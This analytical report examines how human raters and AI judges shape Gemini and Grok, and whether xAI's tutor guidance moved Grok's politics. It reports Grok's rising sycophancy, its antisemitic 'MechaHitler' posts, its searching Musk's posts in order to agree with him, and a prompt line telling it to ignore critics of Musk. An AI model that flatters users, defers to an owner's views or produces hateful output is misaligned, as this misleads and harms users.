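Human ratings do influence Gemini, but Google's statement was about particular raters, and these documents don't identify who supplied the preferences used in training. GlobalLogic's contractors may have supplied some of them, or Google may have gotten them all from other people and used GlobalLogic's ratings only for evaluation.

There is evidence that Google uses ratings to evaluate Gemini and evidence that it uses them to train it. The comparisons of Gemini with Claude look like evaluation, and Google has described its contractors' ratings as measurement ever since Bard. But Manyika and Hsiao wrote that evaluators' feedback becomes part of Gemini's learning, and Google now says publicly that its raters help "train and test" the model. A contractor could easily do both kinds of work in one day without knowing it, since GlobalLogic's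 workers had little idea what Google did with their scores.

Some GlobalLogic workers also rewrote answers, and Google's statement about ratings doesn't cover those rewrites. *Gemini* reports that people revised some of the examples the model learns to imitate. If those examples included GlobalLogic's rewritten answers, its workers affected the model more directly than they could by scoring answers.

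Google collected feedback on factuality, creativity and safety, but when describing this step it does not say who judged the facts. That matters because the skip rule had contractors rating answers on subjects they did not know. Stanford CRFM gave Google no credit for disclosing how it acquires its data, although Google had mentioned human preference data.

### What xAI has disclosed about Grok

xAI has published less than Google, but its documents contain nothing like Google's denial. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the company says that it used reinforcement learning on human feedback, verifiable rewards and model-based graders. Verifiable rewards come from checks that need no opinion, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. Model-based graders are AI systems that score other systems' answers.

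xAI says it used this combination for safety training and "specific capabilities". It does not mention political answers, or how much of the feedback came from tutors and how much from users. The card is also nine months newer than Business Insider's report on the onboarding document, so it can't show how xAI used tutors' scores in early 2025. It does list data from "users or contractors" among the material for the first stage of training, so people's work can enter Grok before post-training begins.

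xAI's job advertisement *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026) describes a role preparing new tutors, improving their training materials and playbooks, and tracking their early performance. It lists familiarity with "human feedback workflows" as a plus. The advertisement is weak evidence of how engineers use the resulting data, but xAI trains Grok on human feedback and employs a large team called Human Data, so it probably uses at least some of that team's judgments.

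Stanford CRFM found no information from xAI on how it acquires data. The Grok 4.1 card had come out only a month before the index, so the graders may have assessed an earlier model.

The card also includes a result that could be a side effect of training on people's preferences. xAI tested sycophancy by asking Grok questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user 7 percent of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19 percent of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23 percent when it did not, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. People tend to like being agreed with, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement. But xAI changed other things between the two models, and the card doesn't isolate the cause.

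### The parallel with Google Search

In its public manual for search raters, Google similarly says that no single rating can directly change how a page appears in search. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the manual now runs to 182 pages and that there are about 16,000 raters, all employed by outside vendors. In the case of search, a court has examined how Google uses the scores.

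Google pools the ratings instead. Pandu Nayak, then its vice president of search, testified in 2023 that Google combines scores for individual results into a score for each query, then combines those across a sample of queries into a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. He estimated that losing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. A proposed change to the search engine can therefore barely move the score and still matter to users.

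Raters also compare results with and without a proposed change. Google ran 124,942 of these side-by-side experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. According to Rijo, these tests led to 4,781 launches, about one for every 180. This is an example of the selection by measurement described above.

The US government's lawsuit against Google for illegally maintaining its monopoly in search showed that Google used human raters' scores for more than measurement. In its September 2025 ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that RankEmbed, an AI system that helps rank web pages, and its successor RankEmbedBERT rely on two main sources of data: a portion of 70 days of search logs and the raters' scores. The court described these scores as "used by Google to measure the quality of organic search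 results".

Google had thus used the same kind of score to measure its search engine and to train part of it, RankEmbed. RankEmbed produced better results than earlier ranking models, though Google trained it on a hundredth of the data. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT was especially helpful with rare queries.

The sentence in the raters' manual can still be true. One rater's score for one page may have no direct effect on that page's position, even though millions of scores together train a ranking system to recognize good pages. But a reader would have been wrong to conclude from the sentence that ratings were only for testing.

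Google's statement about Gemini could be true in the same limited way, since Google again refers to ratings in aggregate and denies only a direct effect. In the search case, Google made such a statement about scores that it did use for training, so the statement alone can't show whether ratings change Gemini.

The parallel doesn't prove that Google trains Gemini on GlobalLogic's ratings, because the court was considering different raters, who scored web pages for Google's search engine. Even within the search engine, training one component on raters' scores doesn't mean that Google trained the others on them. The plaintiffs accepted that Google would not have to give the scores to competitors, so the court had little reason to examine them more closely when deciding the remedy.

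In its ruling, the court cited an expert witness who listed "human evaluation data" among the data that Google and its competitors use to train their models. He was describing the industry, and the phrase could cover many kinds of human judgment. The court also found that Google uses "Search data" to adapt Gemini for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but the plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was.

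Search ratings can also affect what Gemini tells users without changing the model. When Gemini needs current facts, it can look up web pages and base its answer on them, a technique called grounding. Google does this with FastSearch, a system it built on RankEmbed's signals. Suppose search raters consistently score a hospital's page on drug interactions above a forum post. RankEmbed can learn to rank pages like the hospital's higher, which makes FastSearch more likely to retrieve one. Gemini's answer then improves, even if the raters never saw an answer from Gemini.

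### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters too. In 2023 Google was already building systems to imitate human preferences, so it could guide development and monitor its products without asking people each time. The Gemma researchers used a larger model as an "automatic rater" to compare their models with others while they adjusted the training.

In a larger change, a model can now work directly from written guidance. In Gemini 2.5's safety training, part of the score comes from the reward model and the rest from a "Critic", Google's term for a model that engineers instruct to grade answers against written rubrics. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the Critic needs no additional data, so engineers can revise the rubric without collecting new ratings.

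Leaked guidance was hard to interpret partly because tutors may not follow an instruction. A Critic receives the instruction every time it grades an answer, so if xAI put the "hard yes" verdict into a grader's rubric, it would not have to wait for hundreds of tutors to learn it. xAI uses model-based graders but hasn't published their rubrics, so nobody outside the company knows whether they include anything from the onboarding document.

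Google also uses some versions of Gemini to provoke bad answers from the model under test, and others to judge the results. Policy experts help build their policies into the judge models, while Gemini drafts other guidelines that people review before use. The system can produce thousands of examples an hour, and Google has extended it from safety violations to tone, helpfulness and neutrality. Some of these examples go into new training data, so the standard of neutrality a judge model applies can affect the next version of Gemini.

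Models don't apply guidance perfectly either. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarizes Google's advice on checking models used as judges. These models can favor long answers, change their verdict when the order of two options changes, and overrate answers from related models. They can also give neatly formatted answers higher scores for accuracy, a familiar weakness in human raters. Google recommends giving a judge the same answer several times, because widely varying scores suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. It also suggests using separate judges for separate criteria, such as accuracy and tone, and comparing the verdicts of at least two different models.

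Google also wants developers to compare the judges with human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement. Suppose 95 of 100 medical answers are safe and a judge approves all 100. It agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time but misses all five dangerous answers. Discovering this requires people who can identify those five, so a company that replaces its ordinary raters with models still needs some experts.

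Automated judging may also make future leaks less likely, because a rubric for a Critic may never be shared outside the team that wrote it. By contrast, xAI had to show its onboarding document to hundreds of tutors, and Google's contractors received its skip rule through an outside firm.

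## Whether Grok came to behave as its tutors were told

xAI's guidance could have influenced Grok's answers through the tutors' ratings. But in 2025 the company was also rewriting the chatbot's system prompt, letting it search the web and replacing the underlying model, and any of these can change a political answer. A shift in Grok's answers can be attributed to the guidance only if it is consistent with the guidance and nothing else explains it.

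### Grok before and just after the report

A 2024 study found that Grok, like the other 23 language models it tested, gave largely progressive answers to politically charged questions, according to AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024).

Musk presented Grok 3 as a break with this in February 2025, but Nolan reported within about a week that it was producing answers hostile to him. Some users received answers saying that Musk "spreads lies", and others posted screenshots of answers saying that he and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin, the xAI engineer, called the death penalty answer a terrible failure and said the company had fixed it.

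These answers embarrassed Musk, but they are weak evidence about whether Grok followed the guidance. The examples xAI gave its tutors mostly concerned race, gender and immigration, and a model could follow all of them and still say that Musk posts misinformation.

An exchange in June 2025, four months after Business Insider described the guidance, is a better test. Grok told a user that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Grok was still giving answers that Musk considered progressive. However, several studies support what Grok said, so a tutor who heeded the warning about false balance might have scored the answer highly.

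The lean may have lasted because it came from an enormous body of text and the tutors' ratings were few by comparison. The guidance may also have been too new to affect Grok 3 much, since the model could learn only from ratings already submitted. Or xAI may have given political answers little weight in training. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told The New York Times more generally that Grok is "not that easy to control" and criticizes Musk every day.

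### The New York Times test

In September 2025 The New York Times published the most detailed test of how Grok's politics had changed. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a survey research organization. xAI had been publishing its system prompts since May, so the reporters could put an old prompt before each question to recreate the chatbot as it was when that prompt was in use. The fullest summary is The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

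Grok's answers differed a good deal between versions. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with its May 16 prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, in which xAI encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

Grok did not move steadily to the right. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that just after Grok's antisemitic posts in early July, an update shifted its answers clearly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On July 8, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, after xAI had told it to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly, Grok called the same idea "subjective fluff" and said there were scientifically only two.

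According to the part of the article quoted by FlowingData, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions by July 11, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

The totals alone are only modest evidence of a shift to the right. At the lowest count that fits this description, 21 questions moved right and about 14 moved left. If each question were equally likely to move either way, a rightward lead at least that large would occur about one time in six. The division by subject is more informative, and it doesn't fit the tutors' guidance. xAI's reported examples dealt heavily with race and gender, yet answers about discrimination moved left. The clearest moves to the right were on economic questions, which the reported examples hardly touched.

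The dates also limit what this test can show about the guidance. Tutors had the onboarding document by February 2025 at the latest, but the comparison starts in May, so its baseline already includes anything they had taught Grok before then.

Replaying old prompts is a good way to measure their effect. If the reporters used the same model throughout, its training was identical in every run, so the tutors cannot account for any differences between runs. But Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on July 9, and if the reporters switched models partway through, some of the change could have come from training.

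### Grok without the public prompt

The Times also put its questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without the instructions xAI gives the public chatbot on X. This version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

This comparison is the most useful part of the test for judging the guidance. The public chatbot's answers reflect both its training and its prompt. The business version runs without that prompt, so its answers reflect mostly the training, which the tutors' scores would have affected. If tutors had taught Grok to take conservative positions in general, the business version should have taken them too. It didn't, so most of the slant in the public version probably came from the prompt.

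The result doesn't show that the guidance had no effect, because a successful correction would also produce a neutral model. If Grok without a prompt leaned left in 2024 and stood near the middle in 2025, the tutors may have moved it there. Testing this would require an earlier run of the same questions without a prompt, but the published comparison begins with the prompts of May 2025.

"Unprompted" may also be too strong. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that political bias in the API version fell after the company added instructions to the system prompt. Chan found that the API prompt lacked the line about a non-partisan viewpoint, so xAI must have relied on other wording. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed safety text that the company puts ahead of any instructions from the business using the API. Outsiders who leave the system prompt blank may therefore still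 be testing a model with instructions.

Training can also change how a model responds to a prompt. "Politically incorrect" could mean crude jokes or conservative claims about race. A model that had learned from its tutors that hedging about race is a fault might take the instruction further than another model would. Part of the guidance's effect would then appear only when xAI added the prompt, and someone comparing the prompted and unprompted versions would attribute the whole difference to the prompt.

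### Prompt edits, searches and other training

In February 2025, an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump briefly changed Grok's answers without changing its training, which shows how a single line can hide what a model has learned. X users found the instruction in the reasoning Grok displayed when they asked who spread the most misinformation. Babuschkin said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. When Fortune then asked Grok the same question, it answered that Musk amplifies disinformation.

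Musk announced on July 4, 2025 that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The new prompt, with its lines on media bias and political incorrectness, appeared that weekend. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* described some answers in which Grok left out the nuance it had often added about minorities and discrimination.

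The loss of nuance that summer is the closest match to the tutors' guidance, because the "hard yes" on racism against white people discouraged qualifications. But users noticed it just after an update whose prompt would have had the same effect, when the tutors had already been working from their document for at least four months.

On July 8 an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg mocked children who had died in a flood in Texas. Grok replied that people with surnames like hers, "often Jewish", repeatedly appeared in extreme left-wing activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it chose Adolf Hitler, and it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took Grok offline temporarily. Czopek reported that Musk said the chatbot had been "too compliant to user prompts".

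These posts broke at least the spirit of the tutors' instruction to avoid antisemitism unless the user raised it. A new prompt and some provocative users were enough to override whatever the tutors had taught Grok on the subject. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that one sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. The instruction allowing politically incorrect answers may not have been the only cause here, though. xAI restored such an instruction on July 15, which suggests the company did not blame it alone.

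Soon after Grok 4's release, users who asked its view on subjects such as the war in Gaza saw it search X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions of its own, and had then looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could agree. The company changed the prompt to stop this. In the Grok 4 prompt reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), xAI tells the model to trust its own knowledge and values even if search results are about Grok.

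The guidance and Musk's posts express many of the same opinions, so an answer copied from the posts would often look like one that a tutor had rewarded. Grok's agreement with the onboarding document therefore doesn't by itself show that the tutors' ratings shaped its answers.

xAI also had ways to change Grok's training without the tutors. On June 21, 2025, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, which he planned to use in training. The replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. If xAI used any of this material, Grok may have learned political positions from it that no tutor ever scored.

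Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's rightward shift mainly to fine-tuning (further training). In its example, from July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead. A change that fast is easier to explain by an edited prompt than by new training.

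### xAI's own bias scores

xAI has tested some versions of Grok for political bias itself. For Grok 4, it wrote pairs of questions that differ only in which side comes first, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A second AI model compared the two answers for differences in force, hedging and moral language. It scored each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias, and xAI averaged the scores.

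| Model | Date of card | Political-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 0.79 with reasoning, 0.89 without |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | None reported |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | None reported |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 20.4 percent, on a new measure |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | None reported |

Grok 4 Fast's average of 0.79 means that at least 58 percent of the pairs received the worst score, even if every other pair received 0.5. Without reasoning, the minimum is 78 percent. For Grok 4, at most 36 percent of the pairs can have received the worst score.

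The two models came out within months of each other, so a change in the tutors' guidance seems unlikely to explain the gap. Grok 4 Fast was a cheaper, faster model, and xAI may have given it a different prompt. The company credits the prompt with "sharply" reducing Grok 4's bias, but it gives no score for Grok 4 without one, which would have shown outsiders how biased the model was after training.

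The scores also don't indicate which side a model favors. A model that always favored conservatives and one that always favored liberals could both get 0.79. The test might also reward the answer that critics of the guidance found political. If a tester asked whether people can be racist against white people, and then against Black people, a firm yes to both would score 0. A model that explained the competing definitions only in the first case would probably score higher, and so worse.

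xAI then stopped reporting the measure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers deception, sycophancy and overconfidence but not political bias. A related test returned in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* under the name "Epistemic Bias", which also counts opinions that the model offers where it should stay neutral. Since this measure is different, 20.4 percent can't be compared with the earlier averages. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) leaves the test out again.

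### Tests by outsiders since late 2025

Brookings asked seven chatbots the 62 questions of the Political Compass Test and the 16 of a Pew Research quiz, three times each. It compared Grok's answers with Grok's results in a 2024 study by the researcher David Rozado, using the same wording. Grok had moved noticeably right on the Political Compass Test, while the other mainstream chatbots had not changed significantly. On the Pew quiz, Grok still came out as an "establishment liberal". The change on the Political Compass Test supports the idea that xAI did something its rivals didn't, but the researchers used the ordinary chat product, so the system prompt could have caused the change.

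Anthropic instead tested whether a model treats two requests on the same topic alike when they come from opposing political perspectives. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, against 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 for two Claude models and 89 for GPT-5, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A chatbot can score well on this test by helping both sides equally and still give a slanted answer to a neutral question. Stray and colleagues had people rate answers to neutral questions and found no overall lean in Grok's.

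For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* in The Washington Post, Schaul (2026) sent six models more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed. He used the models' APIs, with a prompt that dealt only with length and style, and classified the answers by hand. Grok answered without xAI's public prompt, so this test gives a better view of its training than the Brookings test does.

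Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40 percent of Grok's answers were wholly left-leaning, compared with 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The set of questions was small, so the gap between Grok and Claude could be a single answer.

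On transgender rights, Grok took only the right-leaning side. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public position and suspects that someone intervened on certain topics. This result is also the best match between Grok's behavior and the tutors' guidance in any of these tests, since the onboarding document included misgendering among its examples and xAI's public prompt was not in place. But no outlet has reported which answer about misgendering xAI wanted, and other training or a hidden instruction could have produced the same result.

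In early 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Attack of the Fanboy reported that Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude ultimately answered yes, and Gemini called the question complex. Musk chose the screenshots of these answers as advertising, so they aren't evidence of how Grok usually answers. His promotion does show that about a year after the leak he still wanted flat answers to such questions, as taught in the "hard yes" example.

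Tests in which Grok can look things up have found a stronger lean to the right. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right, while its rivals' favored the left. Nearly 52 percent of Grok's answers about elections contained at least one factual error, the worst rate of the four. That is a disappointing result if xAI was only removing a bias to make Grok more truthful.

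The most lopsided results are from October 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told it not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican in 952 (92 percent) of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97 percent of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

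Much of this seems to depend on the web pages Grok retrieved. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23 percent. When Convovo turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because Convovo made both changes in the same run, the names may have contributed to the refusals. In a smaller run without web access, Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

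Tutors could still have had some influence here, because training affects which searches a model makes and which pages it relies on. But Convovo also found that some of the Grok requests contained extra instructions that the researchers had not written and could not see. This is a problem for every test that uses the API to get around xAI's public prompt.

Grokipedia's articles, which Grok writes, provide a different kind of evidence. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, four AI models judged 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. It favored politicians on the economic right and was less favorable to socially liberal ones.

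Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Grokipedia's version read as though its author were more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats, because it moved the most liberal politicians' biographies further left. Tutors who marked down "woke" answers would probably push all the articles the same way, so this pattern is hard to attribute to their guidance. xAI must also give Grok instructions for writing encyclopedia articles, and those could matter more.

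### What would implicate the guidance

A convincing test would put the onboarding document's sample questions to a version of Grok from before the tutors used the document and to several later versions, all with the same system prompt or none. These studies instead used survey questions, political quizzes, news topics and election ballots, which overlap with the document in only a few places.

Suppose testers ask in 100 different wordings whether people can be racist against white people. The older Grok gives an unqualified yes 20 percent of the time and the newer one 60 percent. This could simply mean that xAI had made Grok blunter, so the testers would also need to ask about disputed definitions that the document did not cover, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. If unqualified answers to those questions rose by 10 points, the other 30 points of the 40-point rise would be specific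 to race.

For the Disney example, testers could instead ask Grok about a diversity quota and about a hiring preference for military veterans. If later versions stopped praising the quota but still praised the preference for veterans, the guidance probably gave Grok a political preference.

Testing the rule about subjects the user had not raised would give the best evidence, because no publicly known Grok prompt includes that rule. Testers could ask each version of Grok to summarize football matches at which fans had shouted racist abuse, and count how often it mentioned the abuse. If later versions mentioned it less often than earlier ones, and other companies' models showed no similar decline, the tutors' guidance would explain the change better than Musk's posts or the line about political incorrectness.

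Testers would need an older version that xAI still offers, and would need to know that the company was adding nothing to their requests. Convovo's experience suggests that they can't just assume nothing was added.

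## What happens when raters judge subjects they do not know

Nobody outside Google and its vendors has seen the scores that contractors gave Gemini under the December 2024 skip rule. But researchers have often asked experts and non-experts to judge the same kinds of answers, and their results are relevant to both sides of the dispute.

The contractor who objected that the rule would reduce accuracy was right if experts judge factual accuracy better than other raters and if skipped tasks actually reach them. Google could also have been right that partial ratings are still useful, if non-experts judge style well and can keep it separate from their opinion of the facts.

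### Spotting a false answer

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers with ChatGPT's in 70 cases of advice on drug treatment. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.94 on which answer they preferred but 0.49 on which answers contained factual errors. The expert found errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced evaluator in 23. In the physicians' answers, the expert found 12 and the beginner four.

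There was only one person at each level, so some of the difference may reflect how strict each of them was. The beginner also picked the same winner as the expert nearly every time, presumably because the physicians' answers were much better. When raters compare two good chatbots, the gap is smaller and the better answer is harder to pick.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions posted on Reddit, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and their scores differed clearly between models. The laypeople rated how clear, trustworthy and usable the answers were, and scored all three models about equally. They weren't asked about accuracy, so the study can't show that they would have missed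 errors. But a company choosing among these models on the lay scores would have learned almost nothing about the differences the physicians found.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that non-experts found even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow potentially harmful advice.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a study of how 115 people judged 15 short exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. In the five exchanges with bad advice, an average of 58 percent of participants recognized it as inaccurate, 23 percent thought it was accurate and the rest were undecided. In the worst case, an exchange about a headache with visual disturbance, 36 percent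 accepted the bad advice.

So laypeople can do much better than guess. However, Denecke and Gabarron chose these complaints partly because participants would understand them easily, and they decided which advice was wrong without asking a clinician. Most adults know something about heartburn, but very few know which antibiotics are dangerous for someone with long QT syndrome.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 laypeople in Britain. When participants didn't know who had written the legal advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In one case, a builder was apparently about to knock down a neighbor's house "accidentally". The lawyer's advice cited the general rule that demolition needs planning permission. The model's advice cited a section and described it as covering conservation areas, though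 the question hadn't mentioned one. A rater without legal training would probably not question that. The experiments show that participants' preference was a poor substitute for a lawyer's check, but not that they preferred worse advice, since the experiments measured willingness to act and not legal accuracy.

### Judging style separately

Google's claim depends on whether people can score one quality of an answer without letting the others influence them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using models that are now old. They asked workers recruited online to check answers for ten kinds of error, from bad formatting to false statements. Agreement was high on whether an answer refused the request (0.94, where the maximum is 1) and lower on whether it contained factual errors (0.64), which take more effort to check.

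The researchers also included answers that a model had written to a different prompt. These answers were off topic, but they should have been no more likely than others to contain false statements or bad formatting. The workers rightly lowered the relevance scores and not the formatting scores, which supports Google's position. But they also reported more factual errors in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and then find faults that fit it.

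In a second experiment, hidden instructions made some answers more assertive and others more hesitant. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves, as a stand-in for experts. The workers had missed many factual errors, and more of them in the assertive answers. Even a simple judgment of style was affected, since the workers wrongly thought that assertive answers repeated themselves less.

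Denecke and Gabarron found that tone made little difference. This conflicts less than it seems to with Hosking and colleagues' result, because Denecke and Gabarron's participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Their 15 exchanges also didn't vary tone and accuracy independently. Hosking and colleagues' study is the better test of tone because readers confirmed that its assertive answers sounded more assertive, though the researchers relied only on their own checks to establish which answers were wrong.

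A language model used as a grader showed a similar split between style and substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade other models' exam papers for a Polish legal qualification. Its scores for style and language were close to the official examiners', but it graded legal substance far too generously and overlooked many weaknesses, even though the researchers had given it the correct analysis. This is only an analogy, since a language model is not a layperson.

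Sometimes a developer needs a non-expert's opinion. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, young people rated ChatGPT's answers more relevant and useful than answers by health professionals, while a group of health professionals saw no significant difference. A developer building a service for young people would want to know this, and the professionals' ratings would not have revealed it. However, the young people's ratings don't show whether the advice was sound.

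Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, divided the work this way. They collected 1,080 answers written by Nigerian health workers, half of them with help from an early version of ChatGPT. Four clinicians rated the answers for accuracy and safety, among other things. Eight women without clinical training compared 128 pairs of answers and chose which was more caring, which was more trustworthy and which was easier to understand. The researchers could therefore learn how patients would see the answers without asking laypeople to guess about drugs. Coyne also favors dividing the work, with factual questions, such as those about medication doses, going to raters with relevant knowledge, and thinks a chatbot's designers may largely decide its tone for themselves.

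### A worked illustration

Suppose an expert correctly judges whether an answer is true 90 percent of the time, and a non-expert 55 percent, slightly better than a coin toss. These rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

If three non-experts vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

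Two extra people have added about two percentage points. Now replace one of the three with an expert. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one non-expert agrees, or if the expert is wrong and both non-experts are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.45²) + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.75

The panel does worse than the expert would alone, because the two non-experts sometimes outvote a correct verdict. If both non-experts note that they don't know the subject and the company drops their scores for truth, only the expert's score counts and accuracy returns to 90 percent. The company can still use all three scores for layout.

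Hiring more non-experts is a poor remedy, because a majority vote would need about 160 of them, all making independent mistakes, to match the one expert.

Dropping scores also works only if an expert was on the panel. If one rater in ten knows the subject and the vendor assigns tasks at random, 73 percent of three-person panels will contain no expert. Once the company discards the scores that carry a note, it has no judgment of whether those answers are true. Skipping leaves the same gap when nobody qualified picks up the task. *Millionaire* (2018), a study of paid online labeling, shows that workers who could skip gave very few wrong answers about speech clips, mostly because they skipped the difficult ones.

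A company could do better by treating the note as a request for help and asking someone qualified to check the accuracy. The new rule's effect therefore depends on what Google did with the notes, which no report establishes.

### Whether the notes survive

According to *REALM* (2026), developers who train models on human labels usually take a majority vote first and discard the record of who gave which label. A note that a particular rater didn't know the subject would be of little use after that. Google may handle its ratings differently, especially if it uses them only for measurement.

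Developers can also try to work out which raters to believe without any notes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with comparisons judged by several people. The method estimates which answer in each comparison is probably better, then how often each rater has picked the better answer, and uses those rates to improve the first estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change. If it correctly learned the accuracy rates in the illustration, it would give the expert's verdict about 11 times the weight of a non-expert's, so the two non-experts could no longer outvote the expert.

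However, the method gives each rater a single track record for everything. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that a person's reliability also depends on which part of a task they are judging. An English teacher with an excellent record on essays would be trusted just as much on questions about heart drugs, where her note is the only warning. The method also estimates reliability from how far raters agree, so it could rate the expert as unreliable if most of the others made the same plausible error.

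A note helps only when raters realize they need to write one. Of Denecke and Gabarron's 115 participants, 109 were at least somewhat confident they could understand health information on their own, and many of them still accepted bad advice. Raters with similar confidence might rate a medical answer and leave no note. The old rule also relied on raters to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

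Even experts are not right 90 percent of the time on every task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, attentive non-experts, online workers and language models classified the same texts. The experts agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on texts where the models tended to agree, but only 60 percent of the time on texts where the models disagreed. On the first group of texts, online workers agreed with one another less than the experts did. A company with few experts could send them the tasks on which models disagree, perhaps assigning more than one expert to each.

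Experts can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions, with and without a model's help. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. A specialist who reads Gemini's confident answer before forming an opinion could make the same mistake.

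Even so, non-expert judgments of fact are probably becoming less valuable. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgments can improve them further. It adds that people qualified to judge long answers are notoriously hard to hire. This gives a commercial reason for xAI's turn to specialist tutors in September 2025, and a reason for Google to spend money on experts for the questions where they make a difference.

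### What a model would learn if Google ignored the notes

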